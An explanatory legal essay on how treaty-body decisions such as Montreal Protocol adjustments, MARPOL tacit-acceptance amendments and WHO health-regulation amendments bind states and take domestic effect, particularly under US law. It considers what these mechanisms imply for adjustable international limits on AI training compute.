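# How international decisions that no legislature ratified take effect in domestic law, and what this means for AI compute limits

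## Two separate questions: is the state bound, and is anyone inside it bound?

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Many treaties set up a treaty body, such as a regular meeting of the member states, a council, a technical secretariat or a court. Some of these bodies can change what the members must do years after they joined, usually without a vote in any legislature. Lawyers must then ask whether the change binds the state in its dealings with other states, and whether it has domestic force, meaning that the state's courts and officials must apply it to companies and individuals. The two answers can easily differ.

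Suppose a treaty caps the output of some chemical at 100 tonnes a day per factory, and every member state has made it a crime to exceed the cap. On Monday the treaty body lowers the cap to 80 tonnes, with immediate effect. On Tuesday a factory produces 90. The state has now breached its obligation to its treaty partners to hold factories to 80 tonnes. Whether a prosecutor can charge the company depends on how the legislature wrote the domestic law. If the statute itself sets the cap at 100 tonnes, producing 90 is not a crime until the legislature amends the statute. If the legislature left the figure to an agency, it is not a crime until the agency issues a new rule. But if the statute prohibits exceeding whatever limit the treaty currently sets, the company may have committed a crime on Tuesday, provided that the constitution allows the legislature to let the treaty body set the limit this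 way.

Limits on the computation used to train AI models raise this problem because a fixed limit becomes less effective as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer arithmetic operations. Drafters of AI treaties therefore want a body that can change the limit quickly.

### When the answers differ

*Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., shows a state's duty surviving after the matching domestic rule disappeared. In 1966 the United Nations Security Council, with the United States voting in favor, directed all member states to embargo trade with Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and it widened the embargo in 1968. The President issued two executive orders that made violations a crime, using a power Congress had already given him by statute. An American company that imported Rhodesian chrome in 1969 put the United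 States in breach and also risked prosecution.

In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which barred the President from blocking imports of a strategic material from any non-communist country while the United States admitted the same material from communist ones. The Soviet Union had supplied 60 percent of American metallurgical chromite the year before, so Rhodesian chrome qualified. The government issued a general license, and companies began importing.

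The plaintiffs included exiles who could not go home and members of Congress whom Rhodesia had refused entry. They conceded that Congress could override a treaty, but argued that it had not quite done so here, because the President could still have honored the embargo by also banning chrome from communist countries or by taking chrome off the list of strategic materials. The judges accepted that some of the plaintiffs had a right to sue, but ruled against them. The judges found that every member of Congress who voted had known the amendment would make the United States a treaty violator. The D.C. Circuit wrote that "Congress can denounce treaties if it sees fit to do so" and that the other branches could do nothing about it.

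None of this released the United States from its duty. In February 1972 the Security Council declared that legislation of this kind would be contrary to states' obligations. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, later described American firms as "legally not complying" with the sanctions, an odd but accurate phrase. It put American tourists in Rhodesia in the same category.

A domestic rule can also exist without an international duty behind it, as most of any country's criminal law does. But sometimes a domestic rule survives in court only because a treaty supports it. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) recounts how Congress protected migratory birds by ordinary statute early in the twentieth century, and two federal trial courts struck the protections down as an intrusion on the states' control of wildlife. The United States then concluded a bird treaty with Britain, covering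 Canada, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the new statute, reasoning that a valid treaty lets Congress legislate on matters that the Constitution might otherwise reserve to the states. Hunters faced a federal ban under both statutes, and the treaty gave Congress the power to impose the second.

### Ratification, and what it leaves open

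Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), ratification is the international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound. Typically, a state's representatives sign the text, and the government obtains any approval its constitution requires, then deposits a document of ratification with the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. Between signing and ratifying, the state's only duty is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the usual way to consent, but a state may also consent by signature or "by any other means if so agreed", and treaty drafters have often used this flexibility. By ratifying a treaty once, a state can agree to be bound by later votes or by its own later silence.

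Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, and they may not use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. The United States therefore could not have answered a complaint about Rhodesian chrome by citing the Byrd Amendment. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains these rules. American courts and the executive branch generally treat the convention as a statement of customary law, the law that arises from states' consistent practice, although one witness told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2016 that in the Senate's opinion it departs from custom in important respects. American courts do not seriously dispute the rule that domestic law is no excuse for breaking a treaty. Mulligan explains that the United States can be in default if an agreement needs a statute and Congress does not pass one.

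International law generally leaves each country to choose how to carry out its obligations, so whether a domestic judge can apply a treaty depends on the country. In some countries, a ratified treaty enters domestic law directly and courts can apply it as they would a statute. In others, it has no domestic force until the legislature passes implementing legislation, a statute that turns the obligation into domestic law. Textbooks call the first kind of system "monist" and the second "dualist", though many of them also criticize these labels.

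Britain belongs to the statute-dependent group, and it treats approving a treaty and enacting it as separate steps. Since 2010 the government has had to put treaties before Parliament. It doesn't need a vote in favor to ratify, but it may not ratify if the House of Commons votes against, though it can try again later. Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, count this as a binding requirement of parliamentary approval but admit that it is borderline. A treaty that passes this stage still needs an Act of Parliament before a British court will enforce it against anyone.

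Countries seldom choose their system with a particular treaty in mind. Cope and colleagues examined data on 108 countries over nearly two centuries and found that legal origins and colonial history explain most of these choices. They also found that countries rarely depart from an inherited model, and usually do so after a major political upheaval. A new treaty will therefore probably have to work with the systems that already exist.

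*International Law in National Legal Systems* (Verdier and Versteeg, 2015), a study of 101 countries between 1815 and 2013, found that direct effect for treaties had become more common, and so had a requirement that the legislature approve a treaty beforehand. These trends fit together well enough for an ordinary treaty, since a legislature that won't vote on the treaty again has reason to insist on approving it first. They fit badly when a treaty body can change the rules later, because the legislature's only vote comes before the body has decided anything.

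### The American rules

The United States mixes the two systems. Under the Constitution's Treaty Clause, the President makes treaties with the advice and consent of the Senate, which requires a two-thirds vote. The President then ratifies the treaty or declines to, although people often say that the Senate ratifies it. The House of Representatives has no part in this process. For an ordinary statute, both houses must pass the same text, and then the President must sign it or Congress must override his veto. Many American commitments avoid the Treaty Clause because Presidents also conclude executive agreements, some with the approval of both houses.

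The Supreme Court has long held that a treaty provision takes effect as domestic law in the United States only if it is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without a further statute. The Supremacy Clause, read alone, would seem to place the country among the direct systems, because it makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". But a provision that is not self-executing binds the United States internationally while leaving existing federal and state law unchanged.

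Punishment is a special case because several lower federal courts have reasoned that some powers belong to Congress alone, so no treaty can exercise them by itself. Spending public money is the clearest example, and creating crimes is another. In *Hopson v. Kreps* (1980), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that treaty regulations which penalize individuals "require domestic legislation" before they have any effect. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the point. If the lower courts are right, no American prosecutor could charge the company whose factory produced 90 tonnes under the treaty alone, however clear its text.

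It is also unsettled whether Congress must pass the statute a treaty needs. The argument goes back to 1796, when the House had to decide whether to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain. Alexander Hamilton held that the House had no right to refuse, because the treaty had already committed the nation. James Madison, then a member of the House, answered that a legislature obliged to carry out every treaty would have no will of its own. According to Mulligan, no judicial opinion has resolved the matter. Madison's position mostly prevails in practice, because Congress can decline to pass the statute and no court will compel it.

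When a statute and a self-executing treaty provision conflict, American courts apply whichever is later. The Supreme Court explained the rule in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) as giving effect to the "latest expression of the sovereign will". A newer treaty can also prevail over an older statute, as it did in *Cook v. United States* (1933). In *The Dubious Constitutional Origins of Treaty Overrides* (2022), Avi-Yonah argues that the rule has a doubtful constitutional basis and that the Court should overrule the nineteenth-century cases behind it. Congress wrote the rule into the tax code in 1988, and by his account hundreds of billions of dollars in tax revenue are involved. Courts still apply the rule, so anyone planning around American law has to assume that Congress can undo a treaty's domestic effect with an ordinary statute.

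The rule compares two dates, and it is not obvious which date counts on the treaty's side when the treaty is older than the statute but a treaty body's decision is newer. That was the situation in *Diggs*. The United Nations Charter dates from 1945 and the Byrd Amendment from 1971, but the Security Council reaffirmed its embargo in February 1972, several months before the court ruled. The judges noted the reaffirmation in a footnote and gave it no weight against the statute. The case is weak authority on this point because the plaintiffs argued from the amendment's meaning, not its date. Still, it suggests that a treaty body cannot restore an obligation's force in American courts just by repeating it.

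### Four kinds of international decision

Four main kinds of international decision can apply to a state without a new ratification. They differ in who decides and in what the state did earlier to become subject to the decision.

| Kind of decision | Example | Who decides | Why it binds the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a treaty's controls | An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | The meeting of the parties | The parties agreed in the treaty that adjustments bind all of them |
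| Annex change by tacit acceptance | New limits in an annex to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships | The parties, through the International Maritime Organization | The state did not object by the deadline |
| Judgment of an international court | *Avena* (2004), on Mexican prisoners in the United States | The International Court of Justice | The state accepted the court's jurisdiction and promised to comply |
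| Decision of the Security Council | The Rhodesia embargo of 1966 | The Council's members | The state joined the United Nations |

States differ in how much protection they have against a decision they dislike. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, so the Council cannot bind it to a new measure it opposes. A party to MARPOL can object to an amendment before the deadline. A party to the Montreal Protocol that loses a vote on an adjustment can neither veto nor object, which makes adjustments the closest existing model for a body that lowers a limit on everyone at once.

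The court judgment differs from the rest because it settles a past dispute between named states. In *Avena*, Mexico complained that American police had arrested its nationals without telling them that they could have their consulate notified. The International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions and sentences of 51 of them, even where a US state's rules barred their claims as late. *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment* (Garcia, 2008) describes what happened when one of the prisoners, Ernesto Medellín, relied on the judgment in Texas. The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international obligation to comply, but held that Texas courts did not have to follow the judgment, because the treaties behind it were not self-executing and Congress had passed no statute to carry it out.

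The United Nations Charter obliged the United States both to obey the Rhodesia embargo and to comply with *Avena*. Congress had already passed a statute that let the President enforce the Security Council's decisions with criminal penalties, so an importer of Rhodesian chrome could go to prison in 1969 for violating the embargo. Congress had passed nothing comparable for the judgments of the International Court of Justice, so Texas could lawfully disregard *Avena* in 2008.

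## How a state becomes bound without ratifying: votes, silence and objections

A treaty normally binds only the states that consent to it. When a treaty body changes an obligation and no legislature votes on the change, someone else must have consented for the state. Under many treaties, delegates' votes at the meeting settle the text but do not give that consent. For example, American delegates joined the consensus for new international health rules in June 2024, but a different administration rejected them thirteen months later, as the procedure allowed.

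More often, governments consent through tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Silence counts as consent here, though it usually doesn't in treaty or contract law, because the parties agreed to that rule when they ratified the treaty. Montreal adjustments also rest on the original ratification, but a government has no objection period in which to refuse a particular one.

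### Tacit acceptance, step by step

MARPOL consists of a short set of articles and six annexes, which hold the detailed rules on oil, sewage, exhaust gases and other pollution from ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, runs the amendment procedure. Article 16 of the convention, which South Africa reprints in its *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), sets out the steps. For a change to an annex, they are usually these:

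1. A party proposes a change, and the IMO's Secretary-General circulates it to all members and parties at least six months before the responsible committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts the change by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting, and sets the date on which the change will count as accepted. That date must be at least ten months away.
3. Parties can object until that date. The change fails for everyone if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
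4. If too few parties object, the change enters into force six months later. It binds every party except those that have declared that they do not accept it, or that they must expressly approve it first.

A single state can therefore opt out of an amendment but cannot stop it from taking effect for other states. The state that opts out remains a party to MARPOL and counts as a non-party only for that amendment.

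In October 2016, for example, the committee adopted rules on collecting data about ships' fuel consumption. The IMO resolution set 1 September 2017 for acceptance and 1 March 2018 for entry into force, sixteen months after adoption. With the six months of circulation included, a proposal takes at least 22 months to become binding. Sometimes no party objects. The committee gave parties until 1 April 2014 to object to a change in the scheme for inspecting older oil tankers, and none had done so by then, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)*. The change took effect that October.

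Sixteen months is quick compared with ratification. States added Annex VI, on air pollution, through a 1997 protocol that each of them had to ratify. The United States signed it in December 1998, the President sent it to the Senate in May 2003, and it entered into force in May 2005 without the United States (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2006). But sixteen months would still be a long wait for a body trying to keep an AI compute threshold up to date.

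In the United States, a section of the US Code, *MARPOL Protocol; proposed amendments*, requires the Senate's consent for changes to the main treaty but lets the Secretary of State decide on changes to most of the annexes. PolicyRisk's *Title 33, §1909* explains that the responsible department or the Environmental Protection Agency must recommend a response at least 30 days before the objection period ends. The Secretary may then declare that the United States does not accept the change. If the Secretary makes no declaration, the country is bound without a Senate vote.

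### Can a legislature approve what it has not seen?

Defenders of this arrangement say that the legislature consented to it when it approved the treaty, since the text included the amendment clause and the limits on that clause. Under Article 16 of MARPOL, a change to an annex must relate to the substance of that annex and be consistent with the convention's articles, and a new annex needs the parties' express acceptance. Legislators who found this too broad could have refused to approve the treaty or attached conditions. They also routinely let domestic agencies set figures, and few people would call an emission limit unapproved because no member of Congress had voted on the number.

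Critics reply that legislators who vote for an amendment clause are only choosing who will decide later. They can't approve the decisions themselves, which may come decades afterward and concern problems nobody had raised at the time. The right to object only partly answers this criticism, because the executive usually holds that right. Tacit acceptance therefore moves power from the legislature to the executive as well as to the treaty body. Some American scholars go further and argue that binding the country this way violates the Treaty Clause.

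The comparison with domestic agencies also has a weakness, because a legislature can overturn its own agency's rule by statute but can't cancel an international obligation that way once the objection period has closed. It can then press the government to leave the treaty or put the state in breach, as Congress did with Rhodesian chrome.

The argument that a legislature consented in advance is stronger when the later change closely resembles what it approved. The argument is convincing when a treaty body lowers a figure that was in the treaty from the start, under a clause written for that purpose, because the legislators could foresee the change. It is much weaker when the change creates a kind of obligation that the treaty never contained, and a general requirement that changes stay on the treaty's subject may not settle whether the legislature consented. The parties to MARPOL have been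 arguing about a change of the second kind since 2025.

### The Health Regulations: one day before the deadline

The International Health Regulations govern how states prepare for and report disease outbreaks that could cross borders. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) can amend them at their annual assembly, and an amendment binds every party that does not reject it or enter a reservation in time. The assembly can also adopt ordinary treaties. The South Centre (2025), a think tank set up by developing countries, contrasts the Regulations with one such treaty, the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which cannot enter into force until states ratify it.

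On 1 June 2024 the assembly adopted a large set of amendments. They created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency", set up a mechanism to finance preparedness and added a committee to oversee compliance. The WHO's Director-General formally notified the parties on 19 September 2024, which gave them until 19 July 2025 to object. For most parties that stayed silent, the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. In 2022 the parties had used the same silent procedure to shorten the objection period from 18 months to ten. Four states rejected that earlier change, so the longer period still applied to them.

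The State Department sent the WHO the American rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. In a joint statement published by HHS, the US health department, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected to the amendments' vague wording, to requirements for digital health documents and to the influence of "unelected global actors" on American policy. They also said the amendments would have bound the United States despite its decision to leave the WHO. This was true for at least the first few months, because the withdrawal took effect only in January 2026.

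Their description of the amendments is more doubtful. Ashley Dalton, then Britain's public health minister, told Parliament in *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025) that the Director-General's emergency recommendations remain non-binding and that each state decides its own response. The South Centre called the rejection misguided. But a government can reject an amendment even if it is wrong about what the amendment does, and the procedure worked as its designers intended.

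Only eleven of the 196 parties rejected the amendments, according to the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. Earlier versions of the Regulations continue to apply to those eleven, which can withdraw their rejections at any time. Letting states opt out allows the rules to change quickly for most parties, but the parties no longer all have the same rules. That may be tolerable for outbreak reporting, but it would matter more for a limit that only works if every state with the relevant industry observes it.

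Neither house of Congress voted on the amendments or on their rejection. The administration happened to change during the ten-month period, and the new one rejected the amendments that the previous one had supported.

### The Net-Zero Framework: a fight over what silence means

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework is a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships through a global fuel standard and a price on emissions. According to the IMO (2025), it would become a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI. Ships that emitted more than the standard allowed would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund. Member states approved the draft in April 2025, and the IMO's environment committee met in October to adopt it.

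*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, describes that session. Several states had already said that a scheme for collecting money went beyond what MARPOL covers, though the IMO's lawyers had advised that MARPOL could accommodate it if the parties so decided. Some delegations then proposed that the committee use explicit rather than tacit acceptance, which Article 16 allows for annexes if the committee decides on it when adopting the change. Explicit acceptance requires two-thirds of the parties, with half of the world's tonnage, to actively accept the change, which then binds only those that have accepted it.

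If MARPOL had 99 parties and tonnage did not count, 33 parties would have to object to stop a change under tacit acceptance. Under explicit acceptance, 66 would have to accept it, so 34 could stop it by doing nothing. The numbers are almost the same, but under explicit acceptance a government that is busy, divided or waiting for its parliament counts against the change. A change might therefore easily fail under explicit acceptance even if its opponents could never persuade 33 governments to object in writing.

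The choice also raised a problem with the dates in the text. The drafters had assumed that the framework would enter into force after sixteen months and had written in fixed dates, with monitoring to begin on 1 January 2028. Explicit acceptance has no deadline, so BIMCO feared that the dates for some requirements might have passed by the time the framework took effect. It could not rule out that those requirements would then apply retroactively.

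The committee never voted on which procedure to use. Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, according to *Discussions on adoption of Net-Zero Framework adjourned to 2026* (2025). CIMAC, an association of engine makers, noted that China and India voted to postpone and that Greece and Cyprus, which had supported the framework in April, abstained. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez told reporters that MARPOL contains both procedures, but that tacit acceptance had served the organization well and he hoped to keep it, according to Argus Media, an energy news service.

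The year's delay did not produce an agreement. By the end of November 2026, several delegations were arguing that any scheme with mandatory contributions falls outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). The committee met from 30 November to 4 December and did not reopen the adjourned session. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) describes the result as a three-page outline with no formal text, with further meetings in April and October 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the new rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than originally planned, and that the first compliance period would start in 2030. Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, saying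 a divided membership would struggle to agree on the detailed guidelines and certification rules that must follow.

Tacit acceptance saves time only after adoption. Silence would have bound most parties once the committee adopted the plan, so opponents fought hard to prevent its adoption. The Maritime Executive, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that an American official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan.

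An opt-out protects a state from the obligation but does much less for its companies that do business abroad, which may help explain why the United States went to this trouble instead of opting out. MARPOL requires its parties to give the ships of non-parties no more favorable treatment than their own. An American ship calling at Rotterdam could have faced the new rules even if the United States had rejected them.

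### What a legislature can keep

The US Senate can attach conditions when it approves a treaty. In its resolution of 24 April 1997, it made its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention subject to conditions that "shall be binding upon the President" (U.S. Senate, 1997). According to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*, one condition requires an American representative to attend every conference that considers amending the convention and to vote on every proposal. It also requires the President to submit any amendment the conference adopts to the Senate for its consent.

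Under the convention's amendment rule, an amendment fails if any party votes against it. If none does and a majority of all parties votes in favor, the amendment binds every party once the states that voted in favor have ratified it. A state that abstained or stayed away would therefore be bound without ratifying anything. The Senate's condition prevents this for the United States by requiring its delegate to vote. If the delegate votes yes, the amendment cannot take effect until the United States ratifies it, which requires the Senate's approval, and if the delegate votes no, the amendment fails.

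The instruction to vote adds no time by itself, but the duty to return to the Senate can add years because no deadline applies. More than four years passed before the President submitted Annex VI of MARPOL to the Senate, where it spent nearly three more. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such a delay would also hold up the amendment for every other party.

The condition does not cover technical changes to the convention's annexes, including its lists of chemicals, which follow a shorter procedure. In November 2019 the parties used this procedure to add Novichok nerve agents, which attackers had used in England in 2018, to the most strictly controlled list. The change took effect for all parties in June 2020 without a Senate vote.

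It is also uncertain how far a President must obey such conditions. In a statement printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), President Clinton promised to implement all 28 of them, but "without prejudice" to his constitutional powers. He added that a condition in a Senate resolution cannot change how the Constitution allocates authority. A condition also binds only the American side. If a treaty counts silence as consent, the Senate can order the President to object in time, but the other parties may treat the United States as bound if he doesn't.

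Some countries require a statute before a change can bind them. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* (2025) explains that Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, required a statute for the 2024 health amendments. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed it on 6 November 2025, seven weeks after the amendments had taken effect for most other states, and the upper house still had to agree. Most of the delay came before parliament was involved. According to the ministry's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, the cabinet adopted its bill on 16 July 2025, more than a year after the assembly had voted and three days before the deadline for objections.

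A government that needs parliament's approval for a change should not stay silent, because silence may bind the state internationally before parliament has agreed. Under the Vienna Convention, a state whose consent violated its own constitution can escape the obligation only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. It is safer to reject the change before the deadline and withdraw the rejection once parliament has approved the change. Under MARPOL, a party can more simply declare that the change will bind it only with its express approval. In either case, the state follows the old rule until its legislature acts, while most other parties follow the new one.

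A legislature can also vote during the objection period without necessarily delaying the change. The European Parliament's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025) records that on 6 May 2025, ten weeks before the deadline, the Parliament voted by 514 to 126 to approve a decision inviting the European Union's member states to accept the health amendments. A ten-month objection period allows time for such a vote. Few legislatures could examine a technical change and vote on it within a few weeks, so a treaty body that wants faster changes will usually leave legislatures a smaller role.

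A duty to notify is the least burdensome check and the weakest. Britain's government reviewed the health amendments, decided to accept all of them and told Parliament on 14 July 2025, five days before the deadline. Dalton reported that the country already complied with all but three areas of new obligation. The notice caused no delay, but it left Parliament very little time to object. If the government had sent it in September 2024, when the period began, members would have had ten months to press for a rejection, and the amendments would have taken effect on the same day.

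None of these checks lets a legislature refuse a Montreal adjustment after the vote. A legislature that wants to influence an adjustment has to instruct the country's delegate before the meeting, and the other parties may still outvote the delegate.

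## How the Clean Air Act turns Montreal Protocol adjustments into US rules

When the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt an adjustment, the new limit binds the United States under international law even if its delegate opposed it, but it does not bind American chemical companies. To bind companies, Congress added a title on the ozone layer to the Clean Air Act, the main federal statute on air pollution, in November 1990. It wrote limits for the listed chemicals into the statute and required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to tighten them if the Protocol became stricter. Adjustments have since changed American rules without a vote in Congress, although Congress itself set the schedules for one pesticide in 1998 and a family of refrigerants in 2020.

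The Protocol limits how much each country produces and consumes of the chemicals it covers, counting consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It began in 1987 with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were the standard refrigerants at the time, and halons, which were used to put out fires.

### How the parties adopt an adjustment

Article 2(9) of the Protocol sets out the procedure for adjustments, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its current wording in *Article 2*. The parties must base an adjustment on the scientific, technical and economic assessments that expert panels prepare at least every four years. The secretariat must send any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only if that fails. The adjustment then needs the support of two-thirds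 of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrialized countries among them.

An adopted adjustment binds all parties. The depositary, which handles the treaty's formal notices, informs them at once, and the adjustment enters into force six months later unless the parties chose another date. They chose another date for one of their 1995 adjustments, which the University of Oregon records as taking effect on 1 January 1997. A proposal normally takes at least a year to become binding, compared with 22 months under MARPOL.

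If 110 developing and 40 industrialized countries voted, an adjustment would need 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from industrialized ones. To block it, the United States would need the support of 19 other industrialized countries or 50 other countries of any kind. Under the original 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 2*, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large economies could together have blocked an adjustment.

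The parties have never had to vote on an adjustment. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, and the parties adopted all of them by consensus. The power to outvote a reluctant state may have helped produce that consensus, but no government has yet had to decide whether to obey an adjustment it voted against.

### Why a new chemical needs an amendment

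An adjustment can change the amount or timing of a control on a chemical that the Protocol already lists. To add a chemical, the parties must use the amendment procedure of the Protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They adopt a text, which then binds only the states that ratify it. The 1987 version of the Protocol's Article 2 contained a sentence, absent from the current version, that made decisions on new chemicals effective after a two-thirds vote. A reader could have taken it to mean that ratification was unnecessary.

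This division fits the argument about advance consent, because a legislature that approves limits on CFCs can foresee tighter limits but not controls on another industry's chemical.

The parties used both procedures when they met in Copenhagen in November 1992. They used an adjustment to bring forward the end of CFC production. They adopted an amendment to control hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are milder substitutes for CFCs, and methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. The amendment could not enter into force until 20 parties had ratified it.

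A new kind of control can also need an amendment. The Copenhagen Amendment limited only the consumption of HCFCs, and the parties added a limit on production through another amendment in 1999. The parties could then change both limits by adjustment, and in 2007 they tightened them.

### The clauses Congress wrote

Congress wrote the first limits into the Clean Air Act itself. Section 604, as printed in the Government Publishing Office's *Title 42*, made it unlawful "for any person" to produce more than a stated percentage of its earlier output. For CFCs, the permitted share fell from 85 percent in 1991 to 15 percent in 1997, and production had to end on 1 January 2000. The Protocol had the same end date at the time, because the parties had adjusted it in June 1990.

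Later adjustments enter the statute through its definitions. Section 601(9) defines "Montreal Protocol" as the treaty "including adjustments adopted by Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force". This is a floating reference, meaning it follows the international rule as it changes. A fixed reference would have adopted the Protocol as it stood in November 1990.

The Clean Air Act's definition of the Montreal Protocol covers adjustments once the parties have adopted them, which is months before they bind anyone internationally, and amendments once they are in force, whether or not the United States has ratified them. EPA has been a little more careful about adjustments than the wording requires. In *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), the rule that carried out the Copenhagen adjustments, EPA pointed out that they had already entered into force.

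Section 606(a) creates the duty to follow. EPA "shall promulgate regulations, after notice and opportunity for public comment" that set a stricter schedule if any one of three conditions holds:

1. EPA determines from current science that a stricter schedule may be necessary to protect health and the environment.
2. EPA determines that substitutes make a stricter schedule practicable.
3. The parties have modified the Protocol to reduce a substance faster than the statute does.

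EPA must use its judgment to decide whether the first two conditions are met, and it must also consider how much time remains under the existing schedule. The third condition depends only on whether the Protocol now sets a faster schedule than the statute. As written, it does not allow EPA to object that the parties were wrong about the science or the cost.

Congress set no deadline for this duty, but section 606(b) lets any person, including a company or campaign group, petition EPA for a faster schedule. EPA must answer within 180 days and, if it agrees, finish the rule within a year. A successful petition therefore sets a deadline of about eighteen months from filing.

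Section 602 links US rules to the Protocol in a less obvious way. Scientists give each chemical an ozone-depletion potential, which compares the ozone it destroys with the ozone destroyed by the same mass of CFC-11, a common CFC that scores 1. The parties can revise these scores by adjustment. Where the Protocol contains a score, EPA's score must be consistent with it, and EPA must put any chemical that scores 0.2 or more on its strictest list, called class I. By setting or revising a score, the parties can therefore push a chemical toward a US ban. When EPA listed methyl bromide in 1993, one of the reasons it gave was the parties' score of 0.7.

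Finally, in section 614(b), Congress described the ozone title as a supplement to the Protocol, under the Protocol's clause allowing parties to adopt stricter measures. It added that nothing in the title releases the United States from its treaty obligations. If a provision of the title conflicts with one in the Protocol, "the more stringent provision shall govern".

Under these clauses, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten American law, but only Congress can loosen what it enacted. For example, the 2018 adjustment widened the permitted uses of the small quantity of HCFCs that industrialized countries may still make after 2020. Section 606(a)(3) covers only faster reductions, so it does not apply to this change, and section 614(b) keeps any stricter American limit in place.

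### Does section 614(b) bind companies directly?

Suppose EPA had done nothing after the Copenhagen meeting, and in 1996 a company produced CFCs at 30 percent of its 1986 level. Section 604 allowed it 40 percent that year, but the adjustment allowed the country none, apart from a few exceptions. If section 614(b) makes the stricter provision bind companies directly, the company broke federal law. If it only sets requirements for EPA's rules, the company did nothing illegal and the United States breached the treaty.

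A prosecutor could reasonably argue from the wording that the stricter figure replaces the weaker one as soon as the two conflict. Congress wrote "shall govern" without mentioning regulations, and it had already defined the Protocol to include adjustments. It had also given EPA a task a few pages earlier, in section 606, so it could have done the same here.

The company's lawyers would have the better of the argument, I think most judges would find, but the point needs some care.

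The Protocol's limits apply to countries. The 1992 text, printed in UNEP's *Annex I*, begins "Each Party shall ensure" and then caps that party's total consumption and production. A national cap of 25 percent does not set how much each company may make, so someone has to divide the total. If adjustments bound companies directly, section 606(a)(3) would also serve almost no purpose, because EPA would have no reason to take public comments on a schedule that was already binding. And since knowing violations of the ozone title are crimes, a court would hesitate to convict a company under a figure that appeared in no American statute or regulation.

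The objection about dividing a cap does not apply when the cap is zero, because there are no shares to allocate. The direct reading is therefore most plausible for a complete ban, though the other two objections remain.

EPA has consistently read section 614(b) as an instruction to itself. In 1993 it wrote that the Act "requires the Agency to establish phaseout schedules" at least as strict as those set by the parties. *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009), the EPA rule that carried out the 2007 adjustment, repeats the point. It also describes the statute's own ban on selling and using most HCFCs as "self-effectuating". EPA evidently distinguished a ban that Congress had addressed to companies from a treaty limit that still needed a rule. Courts do not appear to have decided whether an adjustment can take effect without a rule. The D.C. Circuit's 2006 ruling on methyl bromide exemptions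 concerned decisions of the parties, which have a weaker legal basis in the treaty than adjustments do.

### 1992: ending CFC production four years early

At the Copenhagen meeting, which ended on 25 November 1992, the parties agreed to cut CFCs to 25 percent of 1986 levels from 1 January 1994 and to zero from 1 January 1996. These adjustments entered into force for all parties on 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. EPA published its final rule on 10 December 1993, 22 days before the first new limit applied.

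| Year | CFC production allowed by section 604 | Allowed by the 1992 adjustment | Allowed by EPA's 1993 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 65% | 25% | 25% |
| 1995 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1996 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 1997–1999 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| From 2000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are shares of 1986 production and leave out exceptions, such as production for developing countries and for uses the parties agree are essential.

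EPA issued the final rule twelve and a half months after the adjustment was adopted, and the first limit took effect about thirteen months after adoption. EPA kept to this timetable by publishing its proposal early, on 18 March 1993, six months before the adjustment entered into force. If the rule had been late, companies could have relied on the statute's 65 percent limit, and the United States would probably have exceeded its treaty limit for 1994.

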